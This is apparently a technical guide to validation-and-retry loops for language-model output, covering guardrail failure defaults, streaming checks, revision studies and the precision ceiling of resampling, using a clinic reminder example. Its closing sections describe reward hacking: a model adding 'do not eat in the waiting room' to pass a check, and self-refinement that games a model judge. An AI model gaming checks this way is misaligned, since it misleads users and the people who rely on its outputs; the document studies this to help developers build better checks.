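Products have different defaults, and the names for these defaults can be misleading. OpenAI's guardrails package fails open by default, so if a check crashes, the software continues as if the check had found no violation. In its documentation, OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode and calls the stricter alternative, which raises an error, "fail-secure". Handschuh and colleagues use "Fail-Safe Union" for the opposite design, in which a missing verdict is treated as the most cautious reasonable outcome, such as holding a payment for review.

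In other products, the result depends on the settings or the type of failure. According to *Usage considerations*, Cloudflare's gateway blocks a request if the checking model does not respond and the developer has set at least one category of harm to "block". If the developer has only set categories to "flag", the request proceeds without evaluation. By default, Fiddler AI's guardrail blocks a request if the checking service is unreachable but lets the request through if the service responds and one of its internal checks fails.

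Code can also fail open by accident. Portkey's sample function treats missing check results as a pass. By default, the service leaves these results out of streamed replies, so the function would accept every streamed reply unless the developer changed a compatibility setting. Handschuh and colleagues found similar errors at a programming contest in October 2026. One system recorded an unreachable judge as "yes", and another recorded an unreadable reply as "clean".

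Handschuh and colleagues recommend the cautious outcome when wrongly withholding something does much less harm than wrongly releasing it. They advise against it when withholding is harmful, as with an emergency call. The clinic can fail closed with little harm because the patient still gets the template. As a compromise, when the model judge is down, the clinic could release reminders that pass the rule-based checks and log that the judge did not run.

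If a check times out, the software can rerun it on the same text before using the fallback, since a timeout doesn't mean the text needs to be regenerated. The software should also retry failed calls to the model. Guardrails AI does this automatically after connection errors, timeouts and similar problems, with increasingly long pauses of up to 60 seconds between attempts.

### Why streaming conflicts with the loop

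Many chat applications stream their replies, displaying the text while the model is still writing. The loop, however, relies on discarding a rejected text before anyone reads it. Once a reply is on the screen, the application can only stop it or visibly remove it, as ChatGPT did with answers that contained "David Mayer".

Guardrails AI's table of failure actions marks only `noop` and `exception` as compatible with streaming. *Handling Fix Results for Streaming in Guardrails* describes a way to apply automatic fixes during streaming as well. Each check collects as much text as it needs, and a program then merges the corrections, occasionally with unexpected results when they overlap. Neither source describes a way to reask during streaming.

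Some checks work better than others on partial text. A restricted-term filter has to hold back only as many words as its longest entry contains. A length check cannot fail until the 301st character arrives, and by then the first 300 may already be on the screen. A check can establish that the fasting instruction is missing only when the text is complete.

#### Buffered and delayed checks

With buffered checking, the service holds back each piece of text until it passes the check. This is the default in AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* and in Microsoft's *Content streaming*. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default checking interval of 50 characters, so Maria's reminder would arrive in three or four pieces. In NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, a piece has 200 tokens by default, and the check also covers the last 50 tokens of the previous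 piece. According to NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, pieces of 200 to 256 tokens provide more context, while pieces of 128 tokens appear sooner, but the check can miss a violation that spans two of them.

Buffering can keep a faulty piece off the screen, but the user has already read the earlier pieces. To replace a whole reply before the user sees any of it, the application has to hold all of it until it passes the checks. This is the default described in OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*.

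With delayed checking, the user sees the text immediately while the check runs in the background. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation, which is more than three times the clinic's limit, so a patient could read an entire faulty reminder before the signal came. Microsoft recommends that applications remove the faulty text afterward. AWS's delayed mode cannot mask sensitive information. Once a developer turns on streaming for output checks, NVIDIA's toolkit by default also displays text before checking it.

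Cloudflare does not support checks during streaming. Depending on the interface, it either holds the full reply and delivers it at once, or streams it and only logs the check's result. Portkey checks the complete reply after the user has received it and leaves any retry or fallback to the application.

The model provider can also end a stream. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers during generation and can stop a reply partway through with the stop reason "refusal". The developer then has to reset the conversation before continuing, so applications have to check for this stop reason as well as for "length".

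#### How much time the checks add

*SentGuard* (2026), a study of a classifier that checks text sentence by sentence, gives formulas for the total delay. Let N be the number of tokens, v the model's speed in tokens per second, M the number of pieces and D the time for one check:

- One check at the end: N/v + D
- The model pauses during each check: N/v + M × D
- The model continues writing during each check: N/v + (M − 1) × max(0, D − N/(M × v)) + D

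The average reply in the study had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and a check took 36 milliseconds. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measured generation times of 9.8 milliseconds per token for Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and 99.2 for the larger Llama 3 70B. Together, these figures give the following times.

| Timing of checks | First checked text, 8B | Complete reply, 8B | First checked text, 70B | Complete reply, 70B |
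|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once at the end | 1.60 s | 1.60 s | 15.91 s | 15.91 s |
| Model pauses | 0.13 s | 2.14 s | 1.03 s | 16.45 s |
| Model continues | 0.13 s | 1.60 s | 1.03 s | 15.91 s |

If the model keeps writing during the checks, checking each sentence adds no more time than one check at the end, and the user starts reading much earlier. This is true only if checking a sentence takes less time than writing one. Cloudflare reports that its checks typically add about 500 milliseconds. At that speed, the small model's reply would take 8.1 seconds with 16 checks, even if the model kept writing, compared with 2.1 seconds with a single check at the end.

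Checking every token is more demanding. *Predict, Don't React* divides the time for one check by the model's time per token. A ratio below 1 means the check finishes before the next token is due. For a 36-millisecond check, the ratio is 0.36 with the larger model and 3.7 with the smaller one, so the check would slow the smaller model's visible output to about a quarter of its normal speed.

The clinic avoids this problem because it sends each reminder as a complete text message. If it used the same loop in a chat window, it would have to hold each reply until the reply passed the check. With the small model and one fast check per attempt, a reply that needed three attempts would appear after about 4.8 seconds.

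## How well models repair text when told what is wrong

Every further attempt adds delay and cost, so developers need to know how often a revision succeeds. A revision can fail because the feedback is wrong or incomplete, or because the model does not act properly on correct feedback. Jiang and colleagues, whose first-draft results appeared earlier, designed their study to rule out the first cause. They gave 19 models 480 tasks of each of three kinds:

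- **Exact length.** The text needs a set number of words, between 10 and 500, and has to include several given words or phrases.
- **Lexical.** Given words have to appear in the text, stand at a certain position or end a certain sentence.
- **Compositional.** The text needs a set number of sentences and either has to avoid certain words or keep each sentence within a length range.

A program checked each draft and listed every violation. For a draft that was too long, the list gave the current and required word counts, the number of words to delete and any missing phrase. The program also decided whether the draft passed, so the feedback was always correct and complete. Models could revise up to eight times, with all earlier drafts and feedback still in the conversation.

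The table shows the share of tasks that a model solved with its first draft and after up to eight revisions. The last column averages the final results for the three kinds.

| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% → 99.6% | 71.9% → 99.8% | 96.5% → 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% → 99.0% | 52.9% → 98.8% | 98.5% → 99.2% | 99.0% |
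| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% → 96.2% | 51.3% → 82.3% | 96.9% → 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% → 79.4% | 33.3% → 50.8% | 71.3% → 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% → 1.5% | 22.7% → 24.2% | 26.0% → 26.5% | 17.4% |

These are the best and worst of the 19 models, with three in between. Model size predicts rank poorly. Llama 3.1 8B finished slightly ahead of Llama 3.1 70B, a version almost nine times as large, and far ahead of Qwen3 32B, which averaged 56.0%.

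The number of useful revisions depends on the rule. On exact-length tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 32.4% after one revision, 63.0% after two and 96.0% after four. On compositional tasks, which are closest to the clinic's reminders, it had solved all 480 after two revisions, so a budget of three attempts would have been enough. Some other models gain little from more revisions. DeepSeek V4 Flash had solved 52.5% of the lexical tasks after two revisions and only 54.8% after eight.

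### Same draft, different results

A model's skill at revising is largely separate from the quality of the first draft. Jiang and colleagues tested this by giving pairs of small models identical first drafts for 240 exact-length tasks. Starting from drafts by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the tasks and Qwen3 14B solved 15.8%. Starting from Llama's drafts, Llama solved 76.2% and Qwen3 14B solved 17.1%. Llama also beat two other models from the same drafts, and its smallest lead in any comparison was 42.5 percentage points. A developer could therefore let one model write and another revise.

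The researchers then looked at single revisions. If a draft has W words and the target is N, the requested change is c = N − W. If the new draft has W′ words, the actual change is a = W′ − W, and the remaining error is |c − a|. Suppose a draft has 60 words and the target is 50, so c = −10. A model that cuts four words leaves an error of six. A model that cuts 25 words edits in the right direction but overshoots, increasing the error from 10 to 15.

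Ten models or model versions received the same 72 texts with requests to add or delete between 1 and 50 words. Each model's response curve shows the median actual change, a, for each requested change, c. If a model followed every request exactly, its curve would be the straight line a = c. The models' curves were far from this line in different ways. Qwen3 32B tended to delete too much and add too little. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change was zero for every request from deleting 10 words to adding 20.

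On the 48 texts the researchers set aside to test the curves, Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction in 90.1% of cases. Qwen3 8B did so in 47.4% and left the word count unchanged in 49.8%. A simple classifier could still tell from Qwen3 8B's internal activity whether the draft was too long or too short in 88.0% of cases, the same rate as for Llama. This suggests that the failure occurs after the model processes the feedback, although it does not prove that the model uses the information when it writes.

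The curves describe typical mistakes better than they predict success. Gemma 2 9B's curve was fairly close to the ideal line, but the model solved only 29.6% of the exact-length tasks, because individual edits can miss the target length even when the median is close to it. For six of nine models, guessing that the word count would not change was more accurate in real sequences of revisions than using the model's own curve.

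### Repeated drafts

Most failed sequences contained the same draft at least twice. Jiang and colleagues counted a repeat only if two drafts matched character for character.

| Kind of task | Failed sequences with any repeat | Failed sequences ending in three identical drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact length | 84.8% | 55.4% |
| Lexical | 78.7% | 48.9% |
| Compositional | 90.2% | 71.2% |

Some of the other failures ended in a cycle, in which the model alternated between two, three or four drafts.

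The researchers ran 12 of the models on their own computers at temperature zero, which makes repeats more likely. But random sampling did not solve the problem. On 60 exact-length tasks, Llama 3.1 8B's success rate stayed at about 84%, Gemma 2 9B's rose from 36.7% to 38.9% and Qwen3 14B's fell from 18.3% to 13.3%.

Repeats are a strong sign that further revisions will fail. The researchers took the exact-length tasks that were still unsolved after four revisions and compared sequences made up entirely of repeats with sequences that had none. After adjustment for the remaining error and other differences, the odds of success in the next four revisions were about 5% as high for the all-repeat sequences. This is a correlation, so whatever prevents the model from succeeding may also cause the repeats.

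Strong models rarely return an earlier draft when asked to revise. In the first four revisions of exact-length tasks, 66.8% of Qwen3 8B's new drafts matched an earlier one, compared with 0.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A validation loop can easily compare each new draft with the earlier ones and stop at the first match, even if the checker's message has changed.

### Removing the earlier conversation

A model might repeat itself because the conversation is full of its own failed drafts. Jiang and colleagues tested this by taking sequences that had just produced a repeat and continuing each one in two ways, either with the whole conversation or with only the task, the current draft and the current feedback.

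On exact-length tasks, removing the earlier conversation made Llama 3.1 8B 42.2 percentage points more likely to write something new at the next step, and GLM-4 9B 49.2 points more likely. Final success rose much less, from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM. On lexical and compositional tasks, the effect varied with the model. Removing the conversation made Falcon-H1 7B 36.0 points more likely to write something new on one kind of task and 60.6 points less likely on another. Final success changed by at most about six points in eight of nine comparisons, and the ninth had only 11 cases.

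Part of the harm occurs when the first revision returns the first draft unchanged. The feedback is then also the same, so deleting the earlier conversation recreates the request that led to the repeat. This happened in 209 cases, and the model returned the same text again in 199 of them. To break the repetition, the software has to change something else, such as the wording of the feedback or the model.

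Allowing more revisions did not help much either. The researchers continued 144 failed sequences, 24 from each of six small models, up to revision 32. Only 12 succeeded, 10 of them from Llama 3.1 8B. Another 19 stopped because the conversation had become too long for the model.

### What the feedback has to contain

In the comparison mentioned in the previous section, Handschuh and colleagues tested error messages on one small task. A model had to turn the policy sentence "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt" into a formal rule, which software then tested on six cases the model had not seen. Three of the five initial drafts passed, and the other two had the same punctuation error. The comparison started from those two drafts, so it covers only one kind of mistake. A broader test with 36 drafts for 12 policies gave a similar result. Messages that named the fix raised the number of repairs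 within two attempts from 8 of 15 to 14 of 15.

Results also depend on how the feedback and prompt are formatted. In the 60-task test by Jiang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B solved 83.3% of the tasks with the standard feedback message but only 65.0% with a more structured version. Prompting the model in plain text instead of its built-in conversation format lowered its success on all the exact-length tasks from 79.0% to 47.7%. Developers who run an open model themselves should check the conversation format before they blame the model for poor revisions.

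Models improve their answers very little without feedback. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten items, and GPT-4.1 judged which items an answer met. Models had five turns, including the first answer. In one setting, they could revise but received no feedback. In another, they were told which items they had failed.

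| Model | First answer meets every item | Fifth turn, no feedback | Fifth turn, failed items named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

The gap is larger than an error report alone would produce, because many checklist items came from reference answers and could reveal part of the solution. Still, it is consistent with a 2024 finding by Huang and colleagues, cited by Handschuh and colleagues, that self-correction without an external signal made models less accurate.

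Lee and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole checklist without the list of failed items. It met every item in 75.8% of cases, which means much of its earlier trouble was in knowing what to fix. When models were told about only half of the items, they fixed those and mostly left the others unchanged. A revision prompted by the clinic's length check is therefore unlikely to correct a wrong room number as well.

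Revision can also damage parts that were right. Between the second and third turns without feedback, 19.1% of the checklist judgments for DeepSeek-R1 went from correct to incorrect, while 8.1% went from incorrect to correct. The loop therefore reruns all its checks on every new draft.

### When correct feedback does not help

Models have more trouble using feedback on a wrong answer than feedback on a word count. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which was shown the correct answer, explained the mistake without revealing the solution. Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off. On competition mathematics, even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below the level they would have reached if they had used all the feedback.

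The researchers then examined the questions that two versions of Claude 3.7 still got wrong after ten rounds. They attributed 62.8% to 100% of these errors, depending on the version and the subject, to the model's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Most of the rest came from faulty feedback.

Raising the temperature in each round hardly helped. Drawing 25 answers, discarding those that matched earlier wrong answers and picking one of the others worked better, but accuracy still fell short of the target. The models' confidence and their familiarity with the subject did not explain the failures. Different models got stuck on different questions, which is a reason to try a second model before giving up. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the best current models may use such feedback better.

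### Revision compared with a fresh draft

Revising an answer after feedback gives a model another attempt, which might have succeeded without the feedback. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026), a small programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, solved 56.6% of 378 tasks at the first attempt. Up to eight revisions based on test results raised this to 68.8%, while up to eight new attempts, each given only the original task, raised it to 74.9%.

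Two other studies made similar comparisons. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) used small programming models on 290 cases in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) used mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Study and model | Fresh attempts | Model sees its failed attempt | Model sees its failed attempt and the error details |
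|---|---|---|---|
| Verma, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| Verma, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% |
| İşcan, three models of up to 1.5B | 9.0% | 2.8% | 9.0% |
| Li and Li, Qwen3.6-27B | 26.9% | 10.8% | 24.0% |
| Li and Li, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 24.8% | 10.2% | 8.8% |

Revision with error details never beat fresh attempts. The details offset most or all of the harm from showing the model its failed attempt in two of the five rows, and made little difference in the other three.

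Showing a model its failed attempt seems to do harm because the model copies it. Verma found that 33% to 68% of new programs were nearly identical to the previous one when the model could see it, compared with 2% to 14% for fresh attempts. When Li and Li replaced the model's own failed proof with a failed proof of another theorem, the model almost stopped copying its own proof, and its success rate returned to about the level of fresh attempts. A long or faulty example in the prompt is therefore not enough to cause the harm unless it is the model's own attempt at the same problem.

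Across six model configurations, Verma found that the penalty shrank as first-attempt accuracy rose, probably because a better model's failed program is a better starting point. None of these models is close to the current frontier, so the table does not show whether the best models would also do as well with fresh attempts.

Fresh attempts would certainly do worse on exact word counts. GPT-5.6 Sol's first drafts passed 5.2% of the time, so by the earlier formula for repeated attempts, nine fresh drafts would succeed in at most

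1 − (1 − 0.052)⁹ = 38%

of the tasks. With one draft and eight revisions, the model solved 99.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives 27%, compared with 79.4%.

The difference probably depends on whether the feedback specifies the fix. "Delete 12 words" does, and most of the draft can stay. An error in a proof may mean that the whole approach is wrong, in which case the old attempt is a hindrance. The proof results offer some support for this explanation. Most of the benefit that Qwen3.6-27B got from error messages came from 50 failed proofs written in an outdated version of Lean, where the message pointed to a mechanical fault. With the message, the model solved 25 of these problems, compared with 8 when it saw only the failed proof.

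Fresh attempts also use fewer input tokens than revisions when the conversation is long. In a test with up to 64 attempts per problem, Li and Li measured about 9,100 input tokens for each revision by Qwen3.6-27B and 115 for each fresh attempt. A short reminder makes this difference much smaller.

### Choosing a response to each failure

Developers can test whether revising a rejected draft or generating a fresh one works better in their own application. After each rejection, the software chooses between the two at random and logs the kind of fault and whether the new draft passes, so developers can compare pass rates for each kind of fault. *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026) included such a test for programs that construct numerical methods. The checker accepted 20 of 42 revised proposals (48%) and 25 of 55 fresh ones (45%).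 With so few cases, the true difference could be about 20 points in either direction. With 400 rejected drafts in each group, the margin would be about seven points. The service in the earlier example, with 1,200 rejected first drafts a day, could collect that many within a day.

Until the clinic has such data, the studies suggest these responses:

| What the check found | First response | Reason |
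|---|---|---|
| The reminder has 379 characters | Revision that states the surplus | The message specifies the change, and the rest of the draft is usable |
| The fasting instruction is missing | Revision that names it | Models usually fix faults that the feedback names |
| The reminder contains advice about a dose | Revision with a strong model; with a weak one, a fresh draft with "Do not give advice about medication" in the prompt | A weak model may copy the faulty sentence if it can see it |
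| The text is garbled or repeats itself | Fresh draft at a temperature above zero | The fault may be due to chance, and little of the draft is worth keeping |
| The new draft is identical to an earlier one | One fresh draft or a second model, then the fallback | Further revisions rarely succeed after a repeat |
| The address contains a restricted word | Fallback, and a correction to the list | No correct reminder can pass |

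With a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, the clinic could request a revision after every failure that a correct text can avoid. Two revisions would fix nearly all of these failures, so the clinic would rarely need the fallback. But revision barely helped Ministral 8B, which solved 28.1% of the compositional tasks with its first draft and 28.8% after eight revisions. A developer who has to use such a weak model, perhaps because patient data may not leave the clinic's computers, should try one or two fresh drafts instead of revisions and then send the template.

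## Why more attempts do not remove the errors a check misses

With a strong model and two or three revisions, almost every request ends in a text that passes its checks. Allowing more attempts does not increase the share of those texts that are correct. After a rejection, the same model writes the next draft and the same check is applied to it, so an error that the check cannot detect can appear in the replacement too.

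### The chance of delivering a correct text

Three probabilities describe a loop that regenerates from the same prompt:

- p is the chance that a draft is correct.
- t is the chance that the check accepts a correct draft.
- f is the chance that the check accepts a faulty draft.

A draft is correct and accepted with probability a = tp. It is faulty and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The check therefore accepts a draft with probability s = a + f(1 − p).

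The loop delivers a correct text at the first attempt with probability a. To deliver one at the second attempt, the check has to reject the first draft, which has probability 1 − s, and then accept a correct second draft. Each further attempt adds another factor of 1 − s, so the total for N attempts is:

a + (1 − s)a + … + (1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹a = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The last factor is the chance that at least one of N drafts passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The other factor, a/s, is the share of accepted drafts that are correct. Because a/s does not depend on N, generating more drafts cannot raise the chance of success above this share, which is called the precision ceiling. Iyengar (2026) proves the same formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* for software that generates N drafts and picks an accepted one at random, which gives the same chance of success as stopping at the first accepted draft.

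Suppose p = 0.80, t = 0.95 and f = 0.60. Then a = 0.76, s = 0.88 and the ceiling is 0.76/0.88 = 86.4%. The check rejects 12% of drafts, the same rate as in the earlier calculation of what attempts cost. The table shows the results for 10,000 requests.

| Attempts allowed | Correct texts | Faulty texts | Fallbacks | Faulty share of delivered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,600 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 13.6% |
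| 2 | 8,512 | 1,344 | 144 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 8,621 | 1,361 | 17 | 13.6% |
| 10 | 8,636 | 1,364 | 0 | 13.6% |

Three attempts raise the chance of a correct text from 76% to about 86% and almost eliminate fallbacks. They also deliver 161 more faulty texts than a single attempt.

Dividing the top and bottom of a/s by a shows what the ceiling depends on:

ceiling = 1 / (1 + (f/t) × (1 − p)/p)

A better model raises p, and a better check lowers f relative to t. In the example, halving f to 0.30 would cut the faulty share from 13.6% to 7.3%, and raising p to 0.90 would cut it to 6.6%. If f equals t, the check accepts faulty and correct drafts at the same rate, so the ceiling is p, as it would be with no check.

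### Retrying compared with blocking

Suppose 15% of drafts have faults that the check always catches, such as excess length, and 5% have faults that it never catches, such as a wrong hour. The other 80% are correct, and the check accepts them all. An application can block the rejected drafts and send a fallback, or it can regenerate until a draft passes.

| Response to a rejected draft | Correct text | Text with a subtle error | Fallback |
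|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Regenerate | 94.1% | 5.9% | 0% |

Regeneration raises the share of requests answered with a subtle error because 5 of every 85 accepted replacements (5.9%) contain one. For 10,000 requests, it replaces 1,500 fallbacks with 1,412 correct texts and 88 texts with subtle errors.

Accepting one error for every sixteen correct answers is worthwhile in a chat window where the fallback is an apology, but not for the clinic, whose fallback is a template with the right time, room and fasting instruction. Each retry that passes the check replaces that dependable message with one that may read slightly better but has a 5.9% chance of being wrong. If all requests are equally difficult, a draft accepted at the first attempt is no more reliable than one accepted at the tenth, so the clinic should send everyone the template unless the model's reminders offer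 something the template cannot.

### Code that passed too few tests

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had the small model Llama 3 8B answer mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. With 100 answers per problem, at least one was correct for 82.9% of the problems. With 10,000, this share rose to 98.44%. But software that had to choose one answer by majority vote or by score improved only from 40.50% to 41.41% at best, because it often could not identify the correct answer among the others.

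A few months later, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) at Princeton University gave the first clear demonstration of the limit of accept-or-reject checks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The check was the few unit tests that come with each task, which run a program on set inputs and compare its output with the expected result. The researchers then used extended collections with many more tests to determine whether accepted programs were correct. For most models, they had at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

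Some accepted programs were wrong in ways the original tests could not reveal. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program found them but cut off their decimals, so it would return 2 for 2.5. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Another program put number words in the right order but listed each word only once, even if the input repeated it.

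Accepted programs from weak models were wrong more often than those from strong models. For several models, even unlimited attempts would not have matched the accuracy of a single answer from GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models. Much of this effect came from a subset of tasks with especially poor tests.

### Later attempts when tasks vary in difficulty

The constant 13.6% in the first example holds only if every request is equally difficult. In the Princeton study, the share of accepted programs that were faulty rose with the number of attempts. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted program was more likely to be wrong.

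The study's figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval show how strong this effect can be. The researchers classed 58% of the tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accepted every correct program and 25% of the faulty ones. Applying the success formula to each group and adding the results gives the following table.

| Attempts allowed | Correct program | Faulty program | Nothing accepted | Faulty share of accepted programs |
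|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 21.0% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% | 23.9% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 28.0% | 0.6% | 28.2% |

A developer who put the average accuracy of 55.9% into the simple formula would expect a faulty share of 16.5% at every budget.

The second attempt adds 8.5 percentage points of correct programs and 6.1 points of faulty ones. The third adds 2.8 and 3.9. If a faulty program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the loop should stop after two attempts, even if attempts cost nothing. If it does twice as much harm, the loop should stop after one. If it does ten times as much, the model should not be used for this job. Stroebl and colleagues reached that last conclusion for almost all the models they studied.

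In the researchers' direct measurements, when the harm from an error was set at four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown. For the Code Llama and Command models, however, the faulty share rose more gradually, so many more attempts were worthwhile when the harm from an error was set low. The researchers could not explain the difference.

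### Judges and models that make the same mistakes

Iyengar's October 2026 paper extends the Princeton result to tasks of varying difficulty, mixtures of models and repeated calls to model judges. Its method, SPLIT, estimates the probabilities from a small labeled sample, then divides a budget between writing and checking. On new tasks from seven benchmarks, SPLIT's best variants came within 0.02 to 0.65 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight.

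Retries can be far less useful than an average success rate suggests, simply because some problems are harder than others. Llama 3 8B solved problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. Using the measured rate for each problem, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

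A second model helps less than its own accuracy suggests, since it tends to fail on the same problems as the first. Mixing Llama 3 8B with Google's Gemma 7B gave a gain of 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points calculated by treating their failures as unrelated.

Different model judges also tend to miss the same errors. Iyengar used the verdicts of eight judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar pattern with judges from three model families. All three accepted the same 581 wrong answers to school mathematics problems, compared with about 497 expected if their errors had been independent.

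A majority vote among judges can therefore lower the ceiling, which depends on f/t. This happens whenever the extra votes raise f by a larger factor than t. Iyengar gives a hypothetical case in which 40% of drafts are correct. Judges always accept nine-tenths of the correct drafts and never accept the rest. Among the faulty drafts, 60% are hard to detect, and each judge has a 75% chance of accepting one of these. For the other 40%, the chance is 5%. A single judge gives a ceiling of 56%. With a very large panel, the majority accepts virtually all the hard-to-detect faulty drafts, and the ceiling falls to 50%.

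In practice, the effect depended on the subject. On MATH-500, using the majority of nine calls instead of a single call raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. This lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems but left the average ceiling unchanged. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using nine calls cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the average ceiling from 56.9% to 63.8%.

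#### Better models and harder errors

A stronger model makes fewer errors, but a fixed set of tests catches a smaller share of them. Across 17 models on HumanEval, Iyengar found that the tests' chance of accepting a wrong program rose from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with the Princeton finding, because weak models write so many faulty programs that a larger share of their passing programs are faulty, even though the tests accept few of the faulty ones.

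In the first worked example, a new model with p = 0.90 would reduce the faulty share to 6.6% if f stayed at 0.60. If the new model's errors were harder to spot and f rose to 0.80, the share would be 8.6%. A developer who changes models should therefore measure f again.

#### Picking the highest score

Some applications generate several drafts and send the one that a judge scores highest. Success depends on how reliable the judge's highest scores are. On MATH-500, picking the draft with the highest combined score from many judges and scoring models succeeded in 86% to 93% of cases, while using judges' votes succeeded in about 81%. On GPQA, picking by combined score succeeded in only about 43% of cases, less than the 46% to 49% from a single judge call.

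More drafts can even reduce quality, because the software becomes more likely to find one that the judge scores too highly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that true quality inevitably rises and then falls for a broad class of such methods.

### What carries over to prose

The Princeton study and SPLIT both concern problems with checkable answers, such as programs with extensive tests or questions with a known solution. The formula also applies to prose if people can sort the texts into acceptable and faulty. The studies' percentages do not apply, because they come mostly from older models on tasks much harder than writing a reminder, and because reviewers may disagree about whether a warning is clear enough, which changes p, t and f.

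For a wrong hour in a reminder, f is close to 1, because none of the clinic's three checks compares the draft with the appointment book. The number of wrong hours sent therefore depends almost entirely on how often the model makes them. A current model rarely miscopies a time from its prompt. Suppose it does so in one draft in 1,000, and the checks reject 12% of drafts for other reasons. In 10,000 requests, the clinic would then send about 10 wrong hours if it blocked rejected drafts and about 11 if it regenerated them.

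Later attempts may be riskier, as they were for code, depending on what makes a request difficult. A draft for a patient with three appointments and a long list of preparations is more likely to exceed 300 characters, and it also has more details that could be wrong. A repeated phrase may instead occur by chance and be unrelated to errors in the next draft. To find out whether later attempts are riskier, clinic staff can check a sample of reminders accepted at the first attempt and a sample accepted later against the records. The share of correct reminders among all accepted texts also estimates precision directly, without separate estimates of p, t and f.

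Iyengar's formula assumes that attempts at the same task are independent. Near-identical drafts violate this assumption, and a low temperature makes them more likely. If the record gives a date as 05/12 and the model reads it as 5 December instead of 12 May, it may repeat the mistake in every draft.

### When a revision satisfies the rule and misses its purpose

Revision with feedback also carries a risk that the model will change the text just enough to pass, because the feedback reveals what the check measures. For example, the clinic's check requires the words "do not eat". A model told that they are missing could add "Please do not eat in the waiting room." The text would then pass the check, but Maria would still not know that she has to fast.

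A false reject can become a false accept in the same way. If a filter rejects the address on Cold Spring Road because "cold" is a restricted word, regeneration would end in the harmless fallback, but a model revising the rejected output might remove "Cold" and send the patient to "Spring Road".

In the example with blocking, regeneration left subtle errors in 5.9% of the replacement texts, so revision is safer only if it leaves them in fewer than 5.9% of the texts it repairs. If one revised text in five lost something important, 8% of all requests would get a faulty answer, which is the original 5% plus a fifth of the 15% that needed revision.

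#### Experiments with essays

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested this risk on prose in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They had a model revise each of 23 human-written college application essays five times. A second copy of the same model scored every version from 1 to 10 on a written rubric and suggested improvements. Human annotators with a background in the humanities, three per essay, scored the essays on the same rubric without seeing the earlier versions.

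With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which stalled and then fell in the last round. Human raters agreed with the judge that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but their scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one revision or declined. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and human raters also thought its later essays improved.

The judge's scores depended heavily on how much of the conversation it saw. A copy that saw only the current essay gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between judge and humans also became statistically insignificant when the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. A model judge in a validation loop should therefore receive only the new draft and the material needed to assess it, without the earlier drafts and complaints.

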